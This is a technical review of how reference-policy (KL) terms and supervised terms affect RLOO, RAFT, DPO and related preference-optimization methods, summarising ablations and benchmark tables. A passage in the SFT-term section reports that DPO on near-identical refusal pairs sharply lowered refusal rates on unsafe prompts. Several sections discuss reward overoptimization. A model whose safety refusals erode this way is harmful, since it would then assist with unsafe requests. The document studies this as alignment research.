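The experiment compared RLOO and RAFT on Pythia-6.9B, using the same dialogue dataset and two samples per prompt. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, both methods ended at the same KL from the reference policy, but RLOO earned more reward. At 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and also drifted further from the reference policy.

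Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to RAFT's depending entirely on which sample ranks first, which a strong penalty can change. A more specific explanation is the size of the update at the optimum of the penalized objective. Every response to a prompt has the same penalized score there, so RLOO's update is zero for every pair, while RAFT still selects one response and takes a full step.

In the earlier three-response example, where only A earns a reward of 1 and $\beta$ is 1, the optimal policy raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.73. The table shows how each method treats a pair of A and B as A's probability rises toward 0.73 and the ratio of B's probability to C's stays fixed.

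| Probability of A | Score of A minus score of B | RLOO's weight | RAFT's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Full step toward A |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.08 | Full step toward A |
| 0.73 | 0 | 0 | Full step toward either |
| 0.75 | −0.10 | −0.05 | Full step toward B |

RLOO slows down as it approaches the optimum, while RAFT overshoots and turns back. RAFT's steps near the optimum largely cancel on average, but individual batches keep moving the policy in directions that don't increase the reward. When the KL coefficient is large, the optimum is close to the reference policy, so this movement makes up a larger share of the policy's total distance from the reference. Ahmadian and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by making RAFT's steps smaller when the scores are close.

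These results are consistent with the KL curves of Dong and colleagues, who compared RAFT at different coefficients and found that a larger one reduced drift. Ahmadian and colleagues compared RAFT with RLOO at the same coefficient, and both findings can hold if RAFT responds to the penalty, but less than RLOO does. The settings also differed. Dong and colleagues chose among eight samples and used coefficients of at most 0.1, the value at which Ahmadian and colleagues found equal KL for the two methods. With eight samples, the winner is more often clearly better than a typical sample, so the selection depends less on chance.

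The reward in this comparison again comes from the reward model used in training, and Ahmadian and colleagues state that they did not study overoptimization. They had GPT-4 compare the final models with reference responses, but only at their usual KL coefficients of 0.03 for summaries and 0.1 for dialogue, not at the stronger penalties. RLOO had a higher win rate against the references than RAFT in all six pairings, by 0.8 to 9.9 percentage points.

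### Noise in the reward

Noise in the reward also changes which sample ranks first. Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 to each reward. At 3 and 5, the true reward fell much more under RAFT than under RLOO. Results from Dong and colleagues in 2023 had suggested nearly the opposite, since their noise slowed PPO and lowered its reward but hardly affected RAFT.

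Their settings explain most of the disagreement. Dong and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 1 and chose among 32 samples. Suppose true rewards and noise are both normally distributed, and true rewards also have a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the best of 32 samples then still raises the expected true reward by 1.46, compared with 2.07 without noise. Choosing the better of two raises it by 0.56 without noise, but by only 0.11 when the noise has a standard deviation of 5.

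RLOO handles noisy rewards better because its update is linear in the reward, so independent zero-mean noise cancels out of the expected update and only makes training less steady. In RAFT, noise affects which sample is selected, so the expected gain shrinks while the steps stay the same size. A noisy reward should therefore make RAFT drift further from the reference policy for each unit of improvement, though neither experiment reports KL under noise.

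### Diversity loss when selection repeats

A policy can also lose variety without any flaw in the reward. In the 2023 RAFT experiments, whether this happened depended largely on the sampling temperature. Dong and colleagues measured the share of distinct word pairs in the responses, which was 0.250 for the SFT model, 0.230 after training on samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7, and 0.263 after training on samples drawn at 1.0. This measure pools responses to many prompts, so it could miss a policy that gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt.

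Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) later measured entropy, which does reflect such a change, in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on mathematics problems with four samples per prompt. A program checked the answers, so there was no learned reward to exploit. They compared GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that learns from both correct and incorrect samples, with RAFT++, which adds importance weights and PPO's clipping to RAFT.

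At first, RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO, and its KL from the initial policy grew faster. Its entropy also fell much more quickly. After about 100 iterations its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. GRPO finished slightly ahead, with an average accuracy of 56.3% against 56.1% on the Qwen model and 28.4% against 27.6% on the LLaMA model. Xiong and colleagues conclude that incorrect samples help preserve exploration, since a policy with low entropy rarely tries a different line of reasoning.

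In their experiments, RAFT with importance weights but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT, so limiting each update mattered, even though Ahmadian and colleagues had found that PPO could do without clipping. But raising the upper limit slightly, from 0.2 to 0.28, kept entropy steadier and improved later results on the LLaMA model. A limit on the probability ratio restricts rare tokens most, so loosening it lets the policy strengthen unusual choices.

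Selecting samples by correctness alone does not favor one correct solution over another. The loss of variety comes from how the policy learns. If one line of reasoning accounts for 5% of the correct answers to a problem, four correct samples will all miss it 81% of the time, and training then makes the other lines of reasoning more likely. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) finds that, in a theoretical model of reasoning, RAFT's gradient also widens the gap between likely and unlikely correct paths. To counter this, it proposes discarding samples to which the policy already assigns high probability and adding a KL penalty.

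A loss of diversity may not show up in KL alone. *ReCo* (2026) compares GRPO with a reweighted version on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The two trained policies had a similar KL from the starting policy, but their entropies were 0.04 and 0.16. Neither GRPO nor the reweighted version is a ranking method, but the same can happen in one, because a policy can reach a given KL by concentrating on a few responses or by shifting its probability among many.

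With only a few rounds, how often the samples change does not seem to affect variety much. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 73 counting problems with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which keeps every correct sample instead of only the best. One version drew 192 samples per problem from the base model, and the other drew 64 per problem from the latest policy in each of three rounds. Pass@8 and pass@64 are the shares of problems solved at least once in 8 or 64 attempts.

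| Training | Accuracy | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3% | 80.3% | 98.0% |
| One draw | 66.9% | 83.0% | 95.3% |
| Three draws | 70.1% | 85.6% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, 300 draws | 77.8% | 92.7% | 96.7% |

Refreshing the samples raised accuracy by 3.2 points over a single draw and did not reduce pass@64. But the same model's score could vary by 2.3 points between machines, which is close to the accuracy gain, and the three-round version also trained for more steps on more samples. The pass@64 differences were only one to three problems out of 100. Chaudhry did not track KL or entropy, and pass@64 counts a problem as solved even if every successful attempt uses the same method.

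## Ablations of the reference term in direct preference methods

In DPO and IPO, the reference policy is part of the loss for every pair rather than just a ranking score, so researchers can alter it in more ways than in a ranking method. They have weakened the constraint, swapped or removed the reference policy, updated it during training, adjusted the penalty for each pair, and replaced the KL divergence from which the loss is derived. Most of these experiments date from 2024 and 2025 and used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

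### Weakening the constraint

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models with DPO at several values of beta. One was the Mistral model that the open chat model Zephyr started from, and the other was Tulu 2, based on Llama 2. They trained for up to three passes over 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses by other models. In the table, the win rate is the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2.0, and "correct order" is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability.

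| Beta | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: correct order | Tulu 2: win rate | Tulu 2: correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.57% | 43.5% | 8.50% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 49.5% | 9.38% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 51.3% | 9.96% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 54.4% | 10.46% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 60.5% | 7.86% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | 70.4% | Degenerate text | 68.0% |

The best beta was 0.01 for one model and 0.02 for the other, well below the 0.1 used to train Zephyr and Tulu 2. Halving beta from its best value lowered the Mistral model's score by almost four points and left Tulu 2 worse than before training.

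The "correct order" columns suggest why a weaker constraint helps. Both SFT models rank more than half of the pairs wrongly. DPO's loss depends on the change relative to the reference policy, so it can fall a long way on such a pair before the order reverses. Suppose the reference policy favors the rejected response by 8 nats. When training has made the two responses equally likely, $h$ is 8. With a beta of 0.1, the factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ in DPO's gradient has by then dropped from 0.5 to 0.31, but with a beta of 0.01 it is still 0.48. A loss could instead omit the reference term for pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly and keep it for the rest. With a beta of 0.1, the factor for this pair would then start at 0.69 and reach 0.5 when the responses are equally likely. However, this would weaken the restraint on the pairs where training has to move the policy furthest.

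Both models ranked pairs most accurately at the beta where their output was worst or nearly worst. To look for the cause, Liu and colleagues measured drift as the average change in each token's log probability on held-out responses, without estimating the KL. A small share of tokens changed far more than the rest, and this share grew as beta fell. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-response marker lost the most probability, and policies trained with a smaller beta generally wrote longer answers.

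DPO's reference term applies to whole responses, so it cannot prevent a change concentrated in a few tokens. The log ratio of a 300-token response falls by 10 nats whether every token becomes about 3% less likely or a single token becomes 22,000 times less likely.

The exact optimum is less certain than the overall pattern. Scores on this benchmark typically have a standard error of nearly one point, so the sweep can't show whether a beta of 0.01 or 0.02 is better for the Mistral model. Liu and colleagues also chose each checkpoint by its loss on held-out pairs, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to quality, so a different stopping rule might favor a different beta.

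### Is KL the wrong kind of constraint?

Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, argue that both the type and the strength of DPO's constraint are too conservative. A KL penalty ties the policy to the distribution of the existing data, even if most of that data is mediocre. They propose a *support constraint*, which limits the policy to responses the data covers but lets it choose freely among them. In the three-response example, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a policy that always answers B has a reverse KL of 1.2 nats. A support constraint would not penalize this policy.

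The same freedom is a weakness if the reference policy occasionally produces a bad response that is rated too highly in the preference data. A support constraint doesn't limit how often the trained policy produces a response that the reference policy covers, even if that response is flawed.

Wang and Ge prove a better theoretical guarantee for their constraint than for DPO's and apply the constraint to writing hotels' replies to customer reviews. Their full method beat the best baseline by 17% on an automatic metric, and people preferred it overall 71.8% of the time. It also adds missing facts to the prompts, constructs its own preference pairs and orders them from easy to hard, so these results do not isolate the effect of the looser constraint. The beta sweep supports the claim that common settings are too strict, but it cannot show that a different kind of constraint would do better than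 a well-chosen beta.

### Swapping the reference model

The reference policy can differ from the model that training starts from. Liu and colleagues tried stronger models as the reference. Their Mistral model scored 20.25% with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, compared with 16.25% when it served as its own reference. With the much stronger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, it scored only 15.37%. Tulu 2, by contrast, gained slightly with the Llama reference, reaching 11.17%, but with the Mistral reference it never matched its starting score and produced degenerate text whenever beta was 0.1 or lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference and the trained model need to be similar, for instance by coming from the same family.

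In both successful pairings the best beta was 1.0, at least 50 times the best value with the usual reference, probably because the reference term served a different purpose. With a beta of 1.0, the gradient from a pair becomes small once the policy separates the two responses by a few nats more than the reference does, so the policy learns to imitate the preferences of the stronger reference model. The Mistral policy's final score was almost the same as its reference's 20.55%. The log ratio here no longer measures drift from the starting point, so something else has to limit that drift.

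### Removing the reference from the loss

The simplest reference-free loss is the DPO loss without the reference probabilities, $-\log\sigma(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y_l\mid x))$. SimPO adds length normalization and a margin to it. Liu and colleagues tested the loss without these additions on the Mistral model, which gives a rough check on their purpose. At the best beta, the policy scored 12.84% and its responses averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 for DPO and 205 for the SFT model. When they used the SFT model's probability of the response without the prompt as the reference, the score was 13.63% and the average length fell to 389. So even a reference that doesn't depend on the prompt seems to limit length.

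The best beta for the bare loss was 100, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the higher entropy that a large beta encourages. Another possible explanation is that pairs already in the right order have almost no effect on training at this beta, which limits drift without any reference policy. A pair's gradient weight falls below 1% of its maximum once the chosen response leads by 0.05 nats.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) reprints the scores that Meng and colleagues published with SimPO and adds its own method, ε-DPO. All the methods started from models that could already follow instructions. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to difficult user requests.

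| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0: Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0: Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard: Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard: Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1% | 26.0% | 12.6% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 26.8% | 40.3% | 16.3% | 32.6% |
| IPO | 20.3% | 35.6% | 16.2% | 30.5% |
| ORPO | 24.5% | 28.5% | 20.8% | 25.8% |
| SimPO | 32.1% | 44.7% | 21.0% | 33.8% |
| ε-DPO | 35.6% | 46.4% | 17.2% | 36.7% |

SimPO scored higher than DPO in every column, so a policy can do well without a reference term. The scores do not measure how far each policy moved from the reference policy, or how much of the reason it stayed close was the small learning rate and varied data that Meng and colleagues credit.

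ORPO's results are harder to interpret because Hong and colleagues designed it for pretrained models, and here it started from one that had already been fine-tuned. Whether ORPO beats DPO also depends on DPO's beta. Liu and colleagues cite a score of 14.7% for an ORPO model in a setting comparable to theirs. That is above the 13.42% of the original Zephyr, which used DPO with a beta of 0.1, but below the 16.25% that DPO reached with a beta of 0.01.

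### The objective behind SimPO, optimized online

If the fixed pairs do much of the restraining, SimPO's objective should fail once they are gone. Çağatan and Akgün tested this with Pythia models that summarized Reddit posts. They used RLOO, which samples from the current policy, and compared the usual KL penalty with the entropy bonus from which they had derived SimPO. With the bonus, a sampled response earns

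$$r(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where the KL penalty worked well, every model with the entropy bonus quickly overoptimized, whatever the size of the bonus. At $10^{-7}$, the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models trained stably. The 2.8-billion model overoptimized even at half that rate and never beat its SFT model. Where the 1-billion model improved, it improved about as much without the entropy bonus, so the low learning rate, rather than the bonus, kept it stable.

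The two regularizers have different effects on a policy that has drifted from the reference. Suppose the policy starts to write strange text and gives it a log probability of −3 per token, while the reference policy gives it −6. The KL penalty is $3\beta$ for each token. The entropy bonus is $3\beta$ for the response, and would be larger if the text became less predictable. Çağatan and Akgün describe the bonus as lacking a restoring force. In their runs with the bonus, the KL between successive policies kept growing, and for the 2.8-billion-parameter model even an extremely narrow PPO clipping range of $10^{-4}$ did not stop the growth.

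Reversing the sign of the entropy term, so that the objective penalized entropy, prevented overoptimization in the 1-billion-parameter model at the higher learning rate but did not produce a stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The entropy term therefore contributed to the failure but was not its only cause. Each configuration was run only once, so the odd ranking of the three model sizes is weak evidence about scale.

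They also measured what the reference policy contributes to offline DPO. During a run with the 1-billion-parameter model, the batch average of $\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$ stayed within a narrow range. This fits their view that SimPO's constant margin partly substitutes for the reference policy. But a batch average hides differences between pairs, which a constant cannot reproduce.

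### Moving the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, keep the reference term but update the reference policy as training proceeds. They call the result trust-region DPO and offer two update rules. The *soft update* mixes the weights of the two models after each step,

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}},$$

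where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference's. The *hard update* copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives ordinary DPO.

These methods update the reference because DPO's loss flattens as $h$ grows. If the probabilities of both responses have started to fall by then, the loss can do little to reverse the trend. A hard update resets $h$ to zero, which makes the loss steep again. In the small decision tree where DPO and IPO had moved probability to paths outside the data, the versions with a moving reference moved it back to the preferred path.

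Updating the reference also lets the policy drift further, which is easiest to see in IPO. With a beta of 0.01, IPO's loss is smallest when the gap $h$ is 50 nats. Each hard update moves that target to 50 nats from the new reference, so the total gap can reach 150 nats after two updates. If a soft update runs after every step with $\alpha$ at 0.6, the reference lags the policy by less than one step on average, so the main limit on drift would be the length of training.

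In the measurements, a moving reference does not reduce total drift. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues with several betas, estimated the KL from the SFT model, and had GPT-4 rate responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. At low KL the methods scored about the same. At higher KL, trust-region DPO, which uses the moving reference, scored better than DPO, whose quality declined earlier. Trust-region DPO also had a higher peak, which it reached at a larger KL. The two methods reached the same KL with a beta of 0.01 for DPO and 0.03 for trust-region DPO. At that KL, trust-region DPO had left more probability on both the chosen and the rejected responses than DPO had.

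Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-2B, with a small reward model called PairRM as the judge. Both update rules again produced a higher KL divergence than DPO.

The best update frequency varied widely. On the dialogue data, one pass takes about 1,256 steps, so the preferred $\tau$ of 512 steps gives only two updates. With a $\tau$ of 64 (19 updates), trust-region DPO lost to DPO in 51% of comparisons and won 30%. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, where a pass takes about 480 steps, the best $\tau$ was 32 (14 updates), and values below 16 made training unstable. A developer who replaces a fixed reference with a moving one therefore still has to find by trial how many updates to allow.

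### Adjusting the penalty pair by pair

ε-DPO keeps the reference policy fixed and varies beta instead. At each step it estimates how the policy would treat a pair if beta were slightly smaller or larger. This needs no additional training, because a policy for a nearby beta is approximately a reweighting of the current policy and the reference. If $f$ and $f_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens, the estimates use

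$$(1+\varepsilon)f-\varepsilon f_{\mathrm{ref}}\;\;\text{for}\;\;\frac{\beta}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad (1-\varepsilon)f+\varepsilon f_{\mathrm{ref}}\;\;\text{for}\;\;\frac{\beta}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

A pair gets the smaller beta if the chosen response's lead over the rejected one grows steadily as beta falls, and the larger beta if the lead grows steadily as beta rises. The average beta over the batch becomes the starting beta for the next step.

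The rule is simpler when a response is treated as a single action, because the estimated lead is then the reference policy's lead plus $(1\pm\varepsilon)h$ and only the sign of $h$ matters. The rule loosens the constraint on pairs where the policy has already improved on the reference. If the policy has fallen behind on a pair, the rule raises beta, which also strengthens that pair's gradient. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that in trained DPO policies, the pairs marked for a larger beta had smaller margins on average.

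β-DPO, an earlier method, adjusts beta for a whole batch and does the reverse of ε-DPO, raising beta when margins are large. Its published score on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Llama 3 8B is 43.4%, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 46.4% for ε-DPO. Since opposite rules both beat a fixed beta, the scores alone are weak evidence for either account of which pairs should let the policy move further from the reference.

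In the Gemma-2-2B experiment, ε-DPO reached a higher peak win rate than DPO and did better than trust-region DPO at the same KL. In the Llama 3 runs, a larger $\varepsilon$ made both the forward KL and the win rate rise faster, so the method does not in itself reduce drift from the reference policy.

### Importance weights on fixed pairs

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, start from the reason that DPO's restraint fades. Near the start of training, the DPO loss is roughly a term that rewards a larger $h$ plus a term proportional to $h^2$. If the pairs came from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term would match that of the reverse KL, up to a constant. With fixed pairs the match holds only while the policy is close to the reference. They therefore multiply each pair's loss by

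$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

which makes the fixed pairs stand in for pairs from the current policy. They cap the weight so that a few pairs cannot dominate.

The weight differs between the two policies, even though their DPO loss is the same. With reference probabilities of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the pair of A and B has a weight of 0.94 under $\pi_1=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ and about 0.0001 under $\pi_2=(0.005,0.003,0.992)$. The effect is more extreme for full-length responses. If both responses lose 20 nats relative to the reference, the weight is $e^{-40}$, and the pair has almost no effect on training. It no longer moves the policy away from the reference, but it doesn't bring it back. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as an implicit form of early stopping, and they observed that the average ratio fell during training.

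One test of importance-weighted DPO used Llama-3.2-3B and Reddit summaries, with a gold reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. At a beta of 0.01, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the first pass through the data, then got worse as KL from the reference policy grew. Importance-weighted DPO stayed at a much lower KL and kept its quality through the second pass. At a beta of 0.1, it reached a higher KL than the other methods but also a higher win rate. Its KL tended to settle at about 30 nats, a root KL of about 5.5.

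The cap is another setting to tune. A cap of $e$ (about 2.7) gave the best win rate, about 92%, and also the highest KL divergence. On dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the method's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

### A KL penalty on online samples

Song and colleagues proposed hybrid preference optimization to fix the problem they found in their coverage results. The method adds a reverse-KL penalty, computed on the policy's own samples, to the DPO loss. Generating these samples takes time, but the method needs no reward model.

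Song and colleagues trained Pythia models for one pass on Reddit summaries, with three runs per setting. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Hybrid preference optimization | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Hybrid preference optimization | 50.5% | 49.0 |

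The online penalty both improved quality and reduced drift, which neither trust-region DPO nor ε-DPO did. The comparison does not rule out a larger beta as an alternative, which would also have reduced DPO's drift and might have recovered part of the difference in win rate. The remaining distances from the reference are large for summaries of at most 53 tokens. When training continued for five passes, the penalty kept the KL well below DPO's.

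The gains were smaller on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers. The hybrid method scored 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, which rates multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10, the starting model's score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 after DPO, but only to 8.09 after the hybrid method.

### Replacing the KL divergence

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) ask which divergence would keep the probability of chosen responses from collapsing. They consider penalties of the form $\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,f(z)$, where $z=\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ and $f$ is a function of one number. KL corresponds to $f(z)=z\log z$.

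A DPO-type loss is the same whether this penalty covers all responses or only those in the data. If it covers only those in the data, training can lower the penalty by moving each compared response's probability to the multiple $z$ of its reference probability at which $f(z)$ is smallest. Pipano and colleagues prove that if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the optimal policy gives every compared response at most this multiple of its reference probability. For KL the multiple is $1/e$, so compared responses lose at least 63% of their reference probability. For χPO's combination of KL and chi-squared it is about 0.57. To resist this displacement, a divergence needs an $f$ whose minimum is at $z = 1$ or higher.

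SquaredPO uses $f(z)=\frac12(\log z)^2$, which has its minimum at 1. It replaces the $\log z$ of DPO with $(\log z)/z$, as if each response had its own beta of $\beta/z$. When a response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its effective beta is $10\beta$.

SquaredPO's penalty mainly protects the responses in the data from losing probability, and it barely increases when the policy makes a rare response much more likely. In the earlier example of a response that rises from one in a million to 1%, this divergence is only about 0.0001, far below even the KL of 0.08 nats.

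Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over Reddit summaries with a beta of 0.01, then used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's outputs with the starting model's.

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO also reduced likelihood displacement. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% lost more in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Chosen responses still became less likely on average under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO.

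SquaredPO's win rates were stable, but they never rose more than about a point above 50%, the score of a policy that had not changed at all. The experiment shows that the method prevents damage over four passes, but not that it can learn much while doing so, partly because one pass of DPO gained little here either. Pipano and colleagues did not tune SquaredPO's settings.

The table also shows that χPO declined far less than DPO. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, χPO was the only existing variant that avoided overoptimization at a beta of 0.01, but Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce χPO's published results.

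### Equal drift or best scores

A change to the reference term can raise a score by letting the policy move further from the reference or by producing a better policy at the same distance. Telling these apart requires comparing policies at equal KL from the reference.

| Change | Measure of drift | What the comparison establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller beta | Changes in token log probabilities | Best scores only |
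| SimPO and ORPO, offline | None | Best scores only |
| Trust-region DPO, Pythia 2.8B | KL from the SFT model | Higher quality at equal KL, once KL is large |
| Trust-region DPO, Llama 3 8B | None | Best scores only |
| ε-DPO, Gemma-2-2B | KL from the SFT model | Higher quality than trust-region DPO at equal KL; higher peak than DPO |
| Importance-weighted DPO, summaries | Root KL | Higher win rates for the KL used |
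| Hybrid preference optimization | Reverse KL | Higher win rate at lower KL, with one setting per method |
| SquaredPO | Log ratios of chosen responses | Stable quality after the same number of passes; KL unknown |

Comparisons of best scores also depend on how well researchers tuned the baseline. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gorbatovski and colleagues raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 33.9% with DPO to 43.5% with a moving reference, a gain of 9.6 points. Meng and colleagues had reported 40.3% for DPO in nearly the same setup. Against that baseline, the gain would be 3.2 points.

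## Ablations of the supervised term in ranking and preference methods

A DPO-type loss can improve even as the chosen responses become less likely. An SFT term targets this problem, which most changes to the reference term don't fix. How much the SFT term helps depends on how often the chosen responses become less likely and whether that does any harm.

### When chosen responses lose probability

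Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They measure it by comparing the average log probability of the chosen responses before and after training. They call it benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

In their simplest experiments, a model responded to a statement with one word indicating whether it agreed. DPO then trained it on a single prompt to prefer one word to another. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

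| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

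The cause is how a language model scores words. It multiplies each word's vector by a hidden vector that represents the context. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose No is chosen over Never, and their vectors differ only in one coordinate, which runs from denial to affirmation, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at 1. No minus Never is then +1, so each unit of movement changes the score of Never by −2, of No by −1 and of Yes by +1. No gains on Never, which lowers the loss, but Yes gains on both because the subtraction removes everything No and Never have in common, including their negative meaning.

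For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected response, the score is

$$H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

"Unintentional Unalignment" trained three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. With pairs grouped by edit distance instead, chosen responses gained probability in almost every group. Training therefore often makes chosen responses less likely, but not always, and the effect depends heavily on the pairs.

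In a safety experiment, Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can change behavior. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and the preference pairs ranked refusals above other responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO training on these pairs was meant only to teach refusal, but it lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

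Adding an SFT term prevented this drop. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. DPO also worked without an SFT term on a different set of pairs, made from human-labeled responses. An SFT term can thus counter the damage from pairs whose two responses are too similar, but choosing better pairs avoids that damage without the extra term.

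### How the term changes the update

A short calculation shows why the SFT term works and how large its weight has to be. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log probabilities with respect to the model's weights, and let $s = \beta\sigma(-\beta h)$ be the strength of DPO's push. With an SFT weight of $\lambda$, a small gradient step on one pair moves the model along $(s+\lambda)g_w - s\,g_l$. The chosen response becomes more likely if

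$$\lambda > s\,(c-1), \qquad c = \frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2}.$$

Without an SFT term, the chosen response loses probability whenever the overlap $c$ exceeds 1. A positive CHES score is the same condition with hidden vectors in place of gradients. The overlap can exceed 1 only if the rejected response has the larger gradient, which is more likely when it is also the longer response. Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected response was often longer in their pairs with high CHES scores.

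With a beta of 0.1 and an overlap of 1.5, the SFT weight has to exceed 0.025 at the start of training to stop displacement. Once the gap $h$ has reached 20 nats, DPO's push has weakened and a weight of 0.006 is enough. The calculation ignores the effect of other pairs, but it suggests that a small weight can be sufficient and a fixed weight becomes stronger than necessary as training continues.

### Ranking methods

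Yuan and colleagues removed the ranking part of the RRHF loss and kept the SFT term. The average reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14, and perplexity rose slightly, from 14.37 to 14.74. The Alpaca model started at a reward of −1.18, so the ranking part accounts for 0.11 of the total gain of 0.15. They did not report an ablation without the SFT term, but in preliminary experiments they reduced its share of the loss by multiplying the ranking part by 10 or 100, and the results were worse.

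In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) removed the SFT term from their variant of RRHF, which gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap in quality. They used the variant to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on long sums that the model had solved in at most a quarter of its attempts, and tested the model on 200 other sums.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.63% | 51.50% |
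| SFT on correct solutions | 30.19% | 73.00% |
| RRHF variant, full loss | 39.75% | 77.50% |
| RRHF variant without the SFT term | 6.69% | 28.00% |

Without the SFT term, the model ended up worse than before training. The ranking loss depends only on differences between average log probabilities, so a policy can satisfy it while every ranked response becomes unlikely.

Removing the ranking term instead reduced accuracy only slightly. At its best weights, the term added 1.1 points to pass@1 and 1.5 points to pass@8 compared with SFT on the top-ranked solution alone, and weights of 0.5 or more reduced accuracy. The SFT term therefore accounted for most of the learning in this experiment, as well as any restraint on drift from the reference policy. Removing it eliminated both, so the collapse does not show how much of the damage came from drift, which Hiss and colleagues did not measure.

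In their DPO runs on pairs drawn from easier sums and ranked by the model itself, the model trained with a beta of 0.1 also fell below the base model, to 5.06% pass@1. With a beta of 5 it reached 13.56%, so a strong reference term may be able to prevent a similar collapse without an SFT term.

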